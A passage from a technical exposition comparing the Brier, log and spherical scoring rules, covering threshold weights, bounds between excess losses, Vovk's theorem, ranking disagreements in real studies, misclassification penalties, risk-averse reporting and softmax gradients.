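Moving the truth from the centre to this corner multiplies the log score's penalty for a small error between the two rare classes by about 33, relative to the Brier score's penalty. It reduces the spherical score's penalty for the same error by about 40%. For small errors, forecasts with equal excess loss form a circle around the truth under the Brier score and an ellipse under the log score. The ellipse becomes very narrow in the direction of a side when the truth is close to that side.

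Dawid and Musio treat the small-error formula as a measure of distance between distributions. For the log score, it corresponds to Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. They also note that, under some technical conditions, one can reconstruct the score from such a local measure, so the penalties for tiny errors everywhere in the triangle determine the penalties for large ones. With two classes, the reconstruction is a single integral.

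### A yes/no decision at every threshold

Suppose sandbags cost 10 and prevent flood damage of 100. A householder who wants the lowest expected cost lays them out whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. Compared with someone who knew the outcome, the householder loses 10 from a false alarm (the price of the sandbags) and 90 from a missed flood (the damage minus that price). These losses are 0.1 and 0.9 of the damage. In general, a person with threshold c loses a fraction c of the damage from a false alarm and 1 − c from a miss.

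Now imagine a town in which people with every threshold from 0 to 1 rely on the same forecast r, and let w(c) be the weight we give to those with threshold c. If the flood comes, everyone with a threshold above r has failed to act. If it does not, everyone with a threshold below r has acted for nothing. The weighted losses are

∫ from r to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc if the flood comes,

∫ from 0 to r of c w(c) dc if it does not.

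With w(c) = 2 for every c, the losses for the two outcomes are (1 − r)² and r², the yes/no version of the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln r and −ln(1 − r), the log score. The spherical score has w(c) = (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2). In each case, the weight is the second derivative of the convex function that generates the score.

Only the shape of w matters for comparing errors, so the table divides each weight by its value at 0.5.

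| Threshold c | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.78 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 25.3 | 0.36 |

The weights are the same at 1 − c as at c because all three scores treat the two classes alike. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves that a proper loss does this exactly when its weight function is symmetric. It adds that such a loss is determined by its values for one outcome on half the interval. The asymmetric score from the curve r³ has weight 6c, so it gives almost no weight to people with very low thresholds.

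Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technicalities, every proper score for two classes can be represented this way. In 2005 Buja, Stuetzle and Shen used this representation to build a family of scores with weight w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1). Setting both parameters to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score (up to scale). Raising them together concentrates the weight at 0.5, so the score approaches accuracy. Unequal parameters cover cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Merkle and Steyvers explain that the ratio α/(α + β) acts as the relative cost of a false alarm. The spherical score is not in the family because its weight is not a product of powers of c and 1 − c.

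The representation also gives the excess loss. Suppose the true chance of a flood is s and the forecast is r. Only people whose thresholds lie between r and s decide differently than they would if they knew s, and the wrong decision raises the expected loss of a person with threshold c by |s − c|. The excess loss is therefore the integral of |s − c| w(c) between r and s.

This explains why the log score penalizes a forecast of 0% when the chance of a flood is 10% so much more than a forecast of 10% when a flood is impossible. Both errors mislead people with thresholds below 10%. If the chance is 10%, those with the lowest thresholds lose the most, nearly 0.1 each, and the log score's weight on a threshold c near 0 is about 1/c, so the total loss is infinite. If a flood is impossible, someone with threshold c loses only c, which cancels the growth of the weight near 0 and keeps the total small.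 The result depends on giving substantial weight to extremely low thresholds. Hardly anyone takes precautions against a risk of one in a trillion, yet the log score puts as much weight on thresholds between one in a trillion and one in a billion as on those between 0.01% and 10%.

Every proper score adds up the same basic losses, so it is sometimes possible to rank two forecasters without choosing a score. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss at each threshold, which gives a graph called a Murphy curve. If one forecaster's curve is below the other's everywhere, that forecaster has the better average under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which proper score is used.

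With three or more classes, a single threshold no longer describes a decision. The Brier and log excess losses still split into one threshold integral per class, as if each class were a separate decision, with weight 2 for the Brier score and 1/c for the log score. The spherical excess loss does not split this way, because it depends on the length of the forecast vector, which depends on the probabilities of all the classes.

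### Which losses bound which

A forecaster with a small excess loss under one score may or may not have a small excess loss under another. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, settles one direction. It says that the log excess loss is at least

½ (Σ_j |p_j − q_j|)².

To compare this with the Brier score, let v be the sum of the forecast's overestimates. The underestimates also sum to v because probabilities sum to 1, so the absolute errors sum to 2v and Pinsker's lower bound on the log excess loss is 2v². The Brier excess loss is the sum of squared errors. The squares of positive numbers sum to at most the square of their total, so the overestimates and underestimates each contribute at most v², and the Brier excess loss is at most 2v². The log excess loss is therefore never smaller than the Brier excess loss.

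To bound the excess loss of the spherical score, let t be the angle between the vectors p and q. The distance from q to p is at least ||q|| sin t, so the Brier excess loss, which is the square of that distance, is at least ||q||² sin² t. Since 1 − cos t ≤ sin² t when cos t is between 0 and 1, the spherical excess loss ||q|| (1 − cos t) is at most the Brier excess loss divided by ||q||. In the running example, this bound is 0.097 and the actual spherical excess loss is 0.031.

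The spherical and Brier excess losses also bound each other more tightly. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, states the standard result that if the curvature of the convex function stays between m and M, the excess loss stays between m/2 and M/2 times ||p − q||². With three classes, the spherical curvature along the triangle ranges from 1/3 at the corners to √3 at the centre, so the spherical excess loss is between 0.17 and 0.87 times the Brier excess loss. A sequence of forecasts that approaches the truth under one score therefore also does so under the other.

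A forecast can have a small Brier and spherical excess loss but an arbitrarily large log excess loss. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of happening. Any forecast below 1% has a Brier excess loss of at most 0.0002, and its spherical excess loss is even smaller. The log excess loss is 0.17 for a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰, 2.2 for a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and infinite for a forecast of 0.

Painsky and Wornell proved a general version for two classes. If a strictly proper loss is smooth, convex in the forecast, and zero for a perfect forecast, its excess loss is at most a constant times the log excess loss. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) uses convexity to show that the threshold weight w(c) is at most w(½)/(2c) when c is below ½, and at most w(½)/(2(1 − c)) when c is above it. So w(c) is at most w(½)/2 times the log score's weight at every threshold. The same factor applies to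 the excess losses because they are integrals of the weights. For the Brier score, this constant is twice as large as Pinsker's inequality requires, because the bound is general enough to cover every such loss.

The theorem does not cover the spherical score because its loss is not convex. On a dry day, for example, the loss rises more and more slowly once the forecast chance of rain passes about 64%. But comparing the weights directly shows that, with two classes, the spherical excess loss is at most 0.71 times the log excess loss.

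Painsky and Wornell conclude that someone who does not yet know which loss will matter should minimise the log loss. They tested this on 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. The original forecasts had an infinite log loss, because it had sometimes rained after a forecast of 0%. Painsky and Wornell fitted a simple correction curve to data from January by minimising the log loss, then applied it to the April forecasts. The log loss fell to 0.234. The Brier score, in the yes/no version, barely changed, from 0.0676 to 0.0675, and the error rate for warnings issued at a 35% threshold rose slightly, from 0.0898 to 0.0901. The correction therefore made the log loss finite with almost no effect on the other two measures, but the experiment does not show that minimising the log loss improves them.

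The theorem limits the Brier excess loss only when the log excess loss is small, which requires a model that can get close to the true probabilities. If no available model can, the one with the lowest log loss may have a noticeably worse Brier score than another.

A small excess loss also limits the distance between p and q, but this limit shrinks only as the square root of the excess loss. By the bounds above, a log excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees that p is within 0.01 of q, and halving the guaranteed distance requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) proves that this rate is the best possible for a wide range of strictly proper losses, including the log, Brier and pseudospherical losses, so switching among them can improve the constant but not the rate.

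### Vovk's theorem

The bounds so far concern a single forecast and a known truth. In *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, Vovk (2015) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming true probabilities. Vovk considers an algorithm that forecasts an endless sequence of yes/no outcomes, and compares its total loss with a benchmark, roughly the total loss of an ideal strategy with unlimited computing time. The algorithm is optimal for the sequence if the gap between the two totals never exceeds some fixed number. Each score has its own benchmark, so an algorithm can be optimal under one score but not another.

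Vovk proved that an algorithm that is optimal under the log score is also optimal under the Brier and spherical scores. The theorem covers all computable proper scores that satisfy a condition called mixability, which guarantees that the benchmark exists. The algorithm's gap from the benchmark under the log score is at least twice its gap under the yes/no Brier score, minus a constant. For the spherical score the factor is 1.41. Comparing the threshold weights gives the same factors.

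The converse is false, as an example adapted from Vovk's proof shows. Suppose it never rains, and on day t an algorithm gives rain a probability of 1/(t + 1)^0.75. The forecast starts at 59% and falls to 0.1% by day 10,000. The daily Brier losses are the squares of these probabilities, and they shrink fast enough that their total never exceeds 1.62. The spherical total is also finite. The daily log losses are roughly the probabilities themselves, and their total is about 37 after 10,000 days and 123 after a million, and grows without limit. An ideal strategy would soon rule out rain and incur no further loss. The algorithm is therefore optimal under the Brier and spherical scores but not under the log score, which penalizes it for lowering the probability of rain too slowly.

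Whether a score is as selective as the log score depends on the ratio of its threshold weight to the log score's. Any smooth score in Vovk's class whose ratio stays above some positive number is as selective. For the yes/no Brier score the ratio is 2c(1 − c), which vanishes as c approaches 0 or 1, and the spherical score's ratio vanishes there too. The theorem's support therefore extends to all smooth scores in the class whose ratio does not vanish near 0 and 1, and the log score is the simplest example.

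Vovk recommends the log score for comparing algorithms, arguing that a more selective criterion is likely to lead to better algorithms. The argument is weaker in practice, because people compare algorithms on finite test sets. After any fixed number of cases, the gap is finite unless the algorithm gave probability 0 to something that happened, and the theorem gives no threshold for how large a gap should count against an algorithm. In the example, the average log loss over 10,000 days is only 0.004 and keeps falling.

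Vovk shows that an algorithm that never announces a probability below 1% or above 99% is optimal under all three scores or under none. This equivalence is loose because the log gap can still be about 50 times the Brier gap, even before counting the unspecified constants. Two such algorithms can therefore easily rank differently under different scores on real data.

### Expected loss as a distance

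A forecaster cannot always report exactly what they believe. Someone predicting an exchange rate, for instance, may have to choose from a few bell curves, none of which matches their belief. A strictly proper score guarantees that the honest forecast has a lower expected loss than any other, but not that the other forecasts are ranked by how close they are to it. Friedman argued in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (1983) that a score should also reward being close to the truth. Friedman called a score effective if there is some distance between distributions for which a lower expected loss always means a smaller distance from q.

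The distance must be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The Brier score qualifies because its excess loss is the square of the straight-line distance. The spherical score also qualifies because, for any given q, its excess loss rises with the angle between p and q, and angles meet both conditions. Effectiveness is a weaker condition than Selten's neutrality, which the spherical score fails. Effectiveness concerns only which of two forecasts does better under the same truth, while neutrality concerns the size of the excess loss.

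Bickel (2007) reports in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that Friedman suspected the log score is not effective for any distance. Nau proved this in 1985 in *Should Scoring Rules be “Effective”?*. The distributions A = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), B = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and C = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) are enough to show the problem.

| True distribution | Better forecast (log excess loss) | Worse forecast (log excess loss) |
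|---|---|---|
| A | B (0.194) | C (0.224) |
| B | C (0.194) | A (0.224) |
| C | A (0.194) | B (0.224) |

If these results reflected a distance, A would be closer to B than to C (first row), C would be closer to A than to B (third row), and B would be closer to C than to A (second row). The distance from A to B would then be smaller than itself. Under the Brier and spherical scores, the three distributions are equally far apart, so all the comparisons are ties.

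Nau did not consider this a fault in the log score. Friedman argued for effectiveness as a way to keep forecasters close to their true probabilities, but Nau showed that it adds to strict properness a kind of transitivity between comparisons like those in the table, and it is hard to say why anyone's behaviour should obey it. This objection is strong because a forecaster who believes A only has to choose between B and C, and the log score clearly ranks one above the other. The cycle appears only if we combine the choices of three people with different beliefs. Every smooth strictly proper score, effective or not, also guarantees something weaker, which is that expected loss keeps rising as a forecast moves away from q in a straight line.

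Effectiveness does not settle the choice of score, because the Brier and spherical scores are both effective, for different distances. Some distances have no effective proper score. Nau showed this for the sum of absolute errors and for the largest error in any class, and Gneiting and Raftery add the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. A score can still limit a distance without ranking forecasts by it. In the running example, the log excess loss is 0.092, so by Pinsker's inequality the absolute errors add up to at most 0.43, and their actual sum is 0.40.

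## When the scores rank forecasts differently

The scores can rank two forecasts differently even for a single event. In each comparison below, class 1 occurs and the first forecast gave it the higher probability. Bold marks the lower loss.

| Forecasts | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) against (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) | 0.500 / **0.406** | **0.693** / 0.734 | 0.293 / **0.206** |
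| (0.6, 0.4, 0) against (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) | **0.320** / 0.346 | **0.511** / 0.654 | 0.168 / **0.163** |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0) against (0.05, 0.475, 0.475) | 1.620 / **1.354** | **2.303** / 2.996 | **0.890** / 0.926 |

The log score is local, meaning it depends only on x, the probability given to the class that occurred, so the forecast with the higher x always does better under it. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how a forecast spreads the remaining probability. If R is the square root of the sum of the other squared probabilities, the Brier loss is (1 − x)² + R² and the spherical loss is 1 − 1/√(1 + (R/x)²), which rises with R/x. With three classes, R is 1 − x if all the remaining probability is on one class, and about 0.71 times that if it is split evenly. For a given x, an even split therefore lowers both losses.

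When the probability x given to the correct class is fairly high, splitting the rest evenly among the other classes can make up for a larger shortfall in x under the spherical score than under the Brier score. If class 1 is correct, a forecast with an even split beats (0.6, 0.4, 0) when it gives class 1 more than 0.538 under the Brier score, or more than 0.515 under the spherical score. The forecast (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) therefore beats it under the spherical score but loses to it under the Brier score. With eight classes, the thresholds drop to 0.471 and 0.362. Bickel likewise found that, on a question with eight answers, people who gave the correct one anything from 0.36 to 0.60 could all receive the same spherical score.

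When x is low, the Brier score is more likely than the spherical score to rank forecasts differently from the log score. In the last row of the table, x falls by half but the even split reduces R by only a quarter, so R/x and the spherical loss both rise. The Brier loss falls because R² drops from 0.81 to 0.45, while (1 − x)² increases only from 0.81 to 0.90.

### Two classes

With two classes, R is always 1 − x, so each score depends only on x, and all three rank any two forecasts of a single event in the same order. But the size of the gap between the two forecasts differs from score to score, and these gaps affect averages over several events.

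Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening each time. One forecaster always says 60% and another always says 80%.

| | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of 80% when the event happens | 0.240 | 0.288 | 0.138 |
| Advantage of 60% when it does not | 0.560 | 0.693 | 0.312 |
| Expected loss of 60% | 0.440 | 0.632 | 0.251 |
| Expected loss of 80% | 0.440 | 0.639 | 0.248 |
| Event frequency at which they tie | 70.0% | 70.7% | 69.3% |

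The forecast of 60% has the lower expected log loss, the forecast of 80% has the lower expected spherical loss, and their expected Brier scores are equal. The last row shows that the scores disagree only within a narrow range. Over 1,000 trials, all three scores rank the same forecast first unless the event happens between 694 and 706 times. If the true chance is 70%, the count falls in that range in about a third of such runs.

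The range of event frequencies over which the scores disagree is wider, relative to the probabilities involved, when the event is rare. Forecasts of 1% and 11% have the same average score when the event happens 4.3% of the time under the log score, 6.0% under the Brier score and 6.2% under the spherical score. If the event happens 5% of the time, the log score ranks the 11% forecast higher, while the other two rank the 1% forecast higher.

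*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proved the general result for two classes. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, and the true probability is not 50%, the less confident forecast (the one with more entropy) has the lower expected log loss. The more confident forecast has the lower expected spherical loss, and the two have equal expected Brier scores. This follows from the threshold weights, which rise towards 0 and 1 under the log score and fall towards them under the spherical score.

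This tilt can outweigh a small difference in the size of the errors. Machete showed that for any underconfident forecast, some overconfident forecasts are slightly closer to the truth but have a higher expected log loss. When the truth is 70%, a forecast of 60% does better under the log score than one of 79%, but worse than one of 78%. Machete suggests choosing a score with this in mind, since it is sometimes better to overstate uncertainty and sometimes better to understate it.

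The rule about entropy does not carry over to three classes. When the truth is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the forecasts (0.46, 0.42, 0.12) and (0.54, 0.18, 0.28) have equal and opposite errors. The first has less entropy (0.976 against 0.998) but a lower expected log loss (1.073 against 1.077). Each forecast understates one class by 40%, but the second understates a more common class, which adds more to the expected loss.

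### How much rankings change in practice

Bickel simulated exams to see how closely the three rankings agree. To compare the log score with the others, Bickel gave each simulated person a random log score between that of a uniform forecast and that of a perfect one. This fixed the probability the person had given to the correct answer. The Brier and spherical scores then came at random from the ranges compatible with that probability. Bickel ranked groups of 10, 100 and 200 people, repeating each simulation 500 times. With three or more answers to choose from, the rankings never matched completely, but the average rank correlation was above 0.92 in every setting. (A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.)

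These are the results for groups of 200. The last three rows show how far the worst-affected tenth of people fell in the ranking, as a fraction of the group's size.

| | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, Brier and log | 0.983 | 0.956 |
| Correlation, spherical and log | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| Correlation, Brier and spherical | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Fall when Brier replaces log | at least 6.9% | at least 11.1% |
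| Fall when spherical replaces log | at least 7.5% | at least 11.1% |
| Fall when spherical replaces Brier | at least 2.6% | at least 5.7% |

In a group of 200, a fall of 6.9% is about 14 places. The simulation may overstate the agreement between the Brier and log scores, because it leaves out people who gave the correct answer less probability than a uniform forecast would. Bickel found that the relationship between those two scores weakens quickly at such low probabilities.

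Real exams gave similar results. Bickel rescored five years of a Stanford midterm that instructors had graded with the log score. The 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. On single questions, the correlation between the Brier and log rankings ranged from 0.906 to 0.999. Under the Brier score, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by about 5% of the class on a typical question and by at least 21% on the worst one. On the whole exam, the correlation was 0.991, because much of the effect of how students spread probability among the wrong answers averages out over 15 questions.

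Bickel was also concerned about complaints from students. Under the Brier score, a student could assign the correct answer a probability 0.14 lower than a classmate did on one question and still score at least as well. Under the spherical score, the largest such gap was 0.21. On one question, such cases would have involved 31% of the class under the spherical score and 28% under the Brier score. Bickel therefore recommends the log score for exams and other settings where rankings matter. The argument is strongest when people compare results question by question, since the totals differed much less.

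Correlations were lower in two experiments that Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein published in 1970. In one, 72 people forecast stock prices over ten sessions, assigning probabilities to five classes. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 across sessions. In the other, 30 people forecast the weather, with three to eight classes, and received feedback based on the Brier score. The correlation was 0.876 between Brier and log, 0.830 between spherical and log, and 0.982 between Brier and spherical. Staël von Holstein concluded that the scores gave essentially the same rankings. Bickel reexamined the individual results and found that one weather forecaster rose 11 places when the Brier score replaced the log score, and 15 places when the spherical score did. Another fell 9 places under either replacement.

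### Why high correlations allow large shifts

Both descriptions of the weather experiment are accurate, as Spearman's formula for the rank correlation shows. Without ties, it is

1 − 6D/(N³ − N),

where N is the number of people and D is the sum of their squared changes in rank. Suppose that one person out of 30 moves up 15 places, and the 15 people they overtake each drop by one. Then D is 225 + 15 = 240, and the correlation is still 0.947.

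In a large group, a correlation of ρ means that ranks typically change by about √((1 − ρ)/6) of the group size (root mean square). For ρ = 0.98 this is 5.8%, or 12 places out of 200. For ρ = 0.92 it is 11.5%, or 23 places. Even the correlation of 0.991 for the whole Stanford exam implies a typical change of about 8 places in a class of 200. A researcher studying whether good forecasters have something in common can probably use any of the three scores, but an organiser who awards a prize to the top five needs to choose the score in advance.

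### Yes/no questions about world events

The three scores agree on every single yes/no event, but their rankings can differ over many such events. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions on a website where members of the public predicted world events. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15. The person in third place under the Brier score came last under the log score, because they often gave extreme probabilities and some of those forecasts were wrong.

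Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge that ten people are too few to estimate how common such reversals are. Five of the ten also had similar Brier scores, between 0.17 and 0.23, while the best scored 0.09 and the worst 0.31. One or two badly wrong forecasts were therefore enough to change the order in the middle of the table.

Merkle and Steyvers then tested a well-known finding, that the average of a crowd's forecasts beats most of its members, on 624 people who had each answered at least eight questions. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%. Under a strictly proper score from the two-parameter family of Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, or 53%, which is hardly better than a typical member. This second score treats a false alarm as about a ninth as bad as a miss, much as the householder with the sandbags does.

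The crowd did worse under this score because its average forecast gave low probabilities to upheavals, such as a change of leader or a new conflict. Such forecasts score well when nothing happens, but this score penalises them heavily when an upheaval occurs. Individuals predicted upheavals more often and so avoided some penalties. Under the scores in the family that treat both kinds of error alike, including the Brier and log scores, the average forecast still beat just over 80% of people. The crowd's advantage therefore depended on how the score weighted the two kinds of error, and hardly at all on the choice between Brier and log.

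Merkle and Steyvers recommend deciding the relative cost of false alarms and misses before choosing a score. In their data, once the cost of a false alarm was fixed between 0.2 and 0.8 of the total, the remaining choice of score usually made little difference. But it can still matter. The Brier and log scores both treat the two errors alike, yet they ranked the ten forecasters very differently.

### Football models

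Rankings differ less between scores when the forecasts are similar and there are many of them. *Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football* (Diniz, Izbicki and colleagues, 2017) scored five models on 1,710 Brazilian league matches, each a win, a draw or a loss for the home team. All three scores ranked a model from a popular forecasting website first and an extended version of the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates one strength for each team, last.

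Only the models in third and fourth place changed order. The Lee model, which predicts the number of goals each team will score, was fourth under the Brier and log scores and third under the spherical score. The other model uses only counts of past wins, draws and losses. Lee tended to overstate the probabilities of the most frequent results, so its higher rank under the spherical score is consistent with that score's lighter penalty for overconfidence. But the gap between the two models was well within chance variation under every score, so the swap has no practical importance.

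The three scores ranked the models in almost the same order but differed more in how many pairs of models had significantly different scores. Of the ten possible pairs, Diniz and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in five under the log score, four under the Brier score and two under the spherical score.

### When a wrong classification scores better

Another complaint about all three scores is that they can give a lower loss to a forecast that misclassifies a case than to one that classifies it correctly. If class 1 occurs, the forecast (0.49, 0.51, 0) misclassifies the case because it gives class 2 the highest probability, while (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) classifies it correctly. The first forecast has the lower loss under every score.

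| Forecast | Classification | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.51, 0) | Wrong | 0.520 | 0.713 | 0.307 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | Right | 0.653 | 1.079 | 0.411 |

Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, regard this as a defect in a score used to select classifiers. They call a score superior if every correct classification scores better than every incorrect one. The fixed penalty on misclassified forecasts, described earlier for the Brier score, achieves this. With n classes, the penalty is 1 − 1/n for the Brier score and ln n for the log score, in each case the highest loss a correct classification can have.

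Ahmadian worked out how small the penalty can be. The Brier loss of a correct classification is highest, close to 1 − 1/n, when the forecast is almost uniform. The loss of an incorrect one is lowest, close to 1/2, when the forecast is almost evenly divided between the true class and one other. Any penalty above the difference, 1/2 − 1/n (0.167 for three classes), ranks every correct classification ahead of every incorrect one. For the log score, the difference is ln n − ln 2, or 0.405 with three classes. The same reasoning gives 1/√2 − 1/√n for the spherical score, or 0.130. With two classes, all these differences are zero because a correct classification always gives the true class at least half the probability.

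The penalised scores are still strictly proper, because the penalty is a multiple of the accuracy loss, which is proper, and adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper score. The 2024 proof reaches the same conclusion but wrongly assumes that honest forecasters are never penalised. If the true class probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the class that an honest forecaster rates most probable is wrong half the time, and the forecaster is penalised each time.

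The result also requires a fixed rule for breaking ties. The code released with the 2024 paper counts a forecast as correct if the true class is tied for the highest probability, so a uniform forecast never incurs the penalty. With the original Brier penalty of 0.667, the honest forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an expected loss of 0.953, compared with 0.667 for the uniform forecast. Ahmadian notes that a trained network almost never produces an exact tie, although low-precision arithmetic can cause one. Always breaking ties in favour of the class listed first, for example, removes the problem.

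The guarantee covers individual forecasts but not averages. Suppose one of two three-class classifiers is right six times out of ten, each time giving the correct class 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, and is certain of a wrong class the other four times. The second is right only five times, but with certainty, and in its five mistakes it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. With the original penalty, their average Brier losses are 1.46 and 0.59, so the less accurate classifier scores much better. This is reasonable because the first classifier's probabilities are very poor, but a superior score therefore does not always favor the classifier with the most correct answers.

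The penalty that provides this guarantee also makes the scores discontinuous. If class 1 occurs, changing the forecast from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) raises the penalised Brier loss from 0.65 to 1.34, although hardly anyone would act differently on the two forecasts unless they had to name a single class. The penalised log score is also no longer local, because the penalty depends on whether another class received a higher probability. And because the penalty is constant except where the top class changes, it provides no useful gradient for training. It is useful instead for choosing between versions of a model saved at different points in training.

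Ahmadian and colleagues tested the misclassification penalty for model selection on nine data sets, mostly from motion sensors. They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. The penalised Brier score selected models with a higher macro-F1 than the ordinary Brier score in all 18 comparisons, by 3.0 percentage points on average. Adding the penalty to the log score gave an average gain of 1.8 points. But macro-F1 depends only on the predicted classes, so penalising misclassification was likely to improve it. They did not report the effect on calibration. The Brier comparisons also used the released code's much larger effective penalty, so the score mostly counted errors.

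Ahmadian measured both sides of the trade-off in 2026 on classification tasks using small photographs and images of handwritten digits. The table shows averages for the four hardest versions of these tasks, all with ten classes. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its top class and how often that class was correct.

| Penalty added to the Brier score | Macro-F1 | Calibration error | Log loss |
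|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.194 | 1.230 |
| 0.4 (smallest that separates the groups) | 0.640 | 0.208 | 1.235 |
| 0.9 (original proposal) | 0.648 | 0.225 | 1.246 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

Each increase in the penalty slightly improved the classifications but made the probabilities worse. The classification gain from raising the penalty from the smallest sufficient value to the original one was not statistically significant across the eight planned test settings, and it did not appear in an additional test with 47 classes of handwritten characters.

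Selecting models by their error rate worked as well as using a very large penalty. It gave an average macro-F1 of 0.700 across the four tasks in the table and the 47-class task, compared with 0.685 for the ordinary Brier score. Anyone who needs correct classifications can therefore select by error rate, and report an ordinary proper score beside it if they also need good probabilities.

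## The scores as rewards and training losses

A score can change the forecasts it is used to judge, because organisations pay people by a score and engineers train models to minimise one. Strict properness determines which forecast is best in both cases, but only for a forecaster who cares solely about the expected score and can reach that forecast. A risk-averse person also cares about how much the score varies, and a classifier in the middle of training has not reached the best forecast. In both situations the three scores lead to different forecasts, even though they share the same optimum.

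### Forecasters who dislike risk

Suppose a forecaster receives a payment m_i(p) if class i occurs and has a concave utility function u, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The forecaster then maximises the average of u(m_i) instead of the average payment.

Near the best report, a small extra payment when class i occurs is worth u'(m_i) times its amount. The forecaster therefore acts like a person with no aversion to risk whose belief in class i is proportional to q_i u'(m_i). A strictly proper score leads that person to report that belief, so the best report satisfies

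p_i = q_i u'(m_i(p)) / Σ_j q_j u'(m_j(p)).

Bickel derives this condition for each of the three scores. If u is linear, u' is the same for every class and the condition reduces to p = q. For a risk-averse forecaster, u' is largest for the classes that would bring the smallest reward, which are the ones the forecaster considers unlikely. The forecaster therefore raises the probabilities of those classes, which moves the forecast towards uniform. A risk-seeking forecaster makes the forecast more extreme instead.

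To get numerical results, Bickel uses the utility function −exp(−m/R), where R is the person's risk tolerance. This is roughly the largest R for which they would accept an even chance of winning R or losing R/2. If the payment is b ln p_i plus a constant, the condition holds when p_i is proportional to q_i raised to the power 1/(1 + b/R).

In the running example, q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), suppose a uniform forecast pays nothing and a forecast that is certain of the correct class pays $1,000. For a forecaster with a risk tolerance of $1,000, the best report under the log score is about (0.42, 0.32, 0.26). The reported probability of class 1 drops from 0.5 to 0.419 under the log score, 0.414 under the Brier score and 0.402 under the spherical score. With a risk tolerance of $10,000, the best report for class 1 under the log score is 0.486.

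Bickel found the same order over a wide range of stakes and numbers of classes, with the maximum distortion smallest under the log score and greatest under the spherical score. The log score can distort least even though only it can produce an infinite loss, because the distortion depends on the gap between the payments for different classes. With two classes, the log score has the smallest gap for any report between 50% and 88.5%. Above that, the spherical score's gap is smaller, so the log score's advantage does not extend to people who are nearly certain.

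The result also depends on how we scale the payments. Bickel gives all three scores the same payment for certainty and the same payment for a uniform forecast. With two classes, this stretches the spherical score 2.37 times as much as the log score, and the Brier score 1.39 times as much. Suppose we instead match the payments for certainty and for a forecast that gives the correct class 0.28 and one other class 0.72. With four classes and small stakes, the largest distortion is then about a quarter smaller under the Brier score than under the log score. Bickel considers such scalings artificial because a uniform forecast would receive different payments under different scores.

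For most purposes the stakes matter more than the choice of score. With four classes and log payments, no distortion exceeds 3 percentage points if b is below 7.5% of the risk tolerance. Someone with a tolerance of $10,000 could therefore earn about $1,040 more for a correct forecast made with certainty than for a uniform forecast and still report almost honestly. Bickel also cites a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson in which the steepness of the payments affected people's reports but the choice among the three scores made little difference. The distortion can still be large when utility is strongly curved. In a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler with Brier payments, a forecaster who believed an event had a 90% probability did best to report 64%. An organiser who knows the forecaster's utility function can remove the distortion by paying the amount whose utility equals the score,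 but organisers rarely know it.

### Gradients with respect to the logits

A classifier's forecasts result from many small training steps and do not depend on an attitude to risk. Each step changes the logits z_k in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits gives the direction of the change and how steeply the loss falls.

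Raising z_k changes p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and every other p_j at the rate −p_j p_k. Write y for the outcome vector and i for the class that occurs. The log loss is −z_i + ln Σ_j exp(z_j), which we can differentiate directly. For the Brier loss, the derivative with respect to p_j is 2(p_j − y_j), and the chain rule does the rest. For the spherical loss, the softmax denominator cancels, leaving 1 − exp(z_i) / √(Σ_j exp(2z_j)). The derivatives with respect to z_k are:

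- Log: p_k − y_k
- Brier: 2p_k[(p_k − y_k) − Σ_j p_j(p_j − y_j)]
- Spherical: (p_i/||p||)(p_k²/||p||² − y_k)

The table shows the gradient for the logit of class 1 when class 1 occurs. A negative number means training raises this logit, and a larger magnitude means a stronger correction.

| Forecast | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | −0.02 | −0.001 | −0.0002 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
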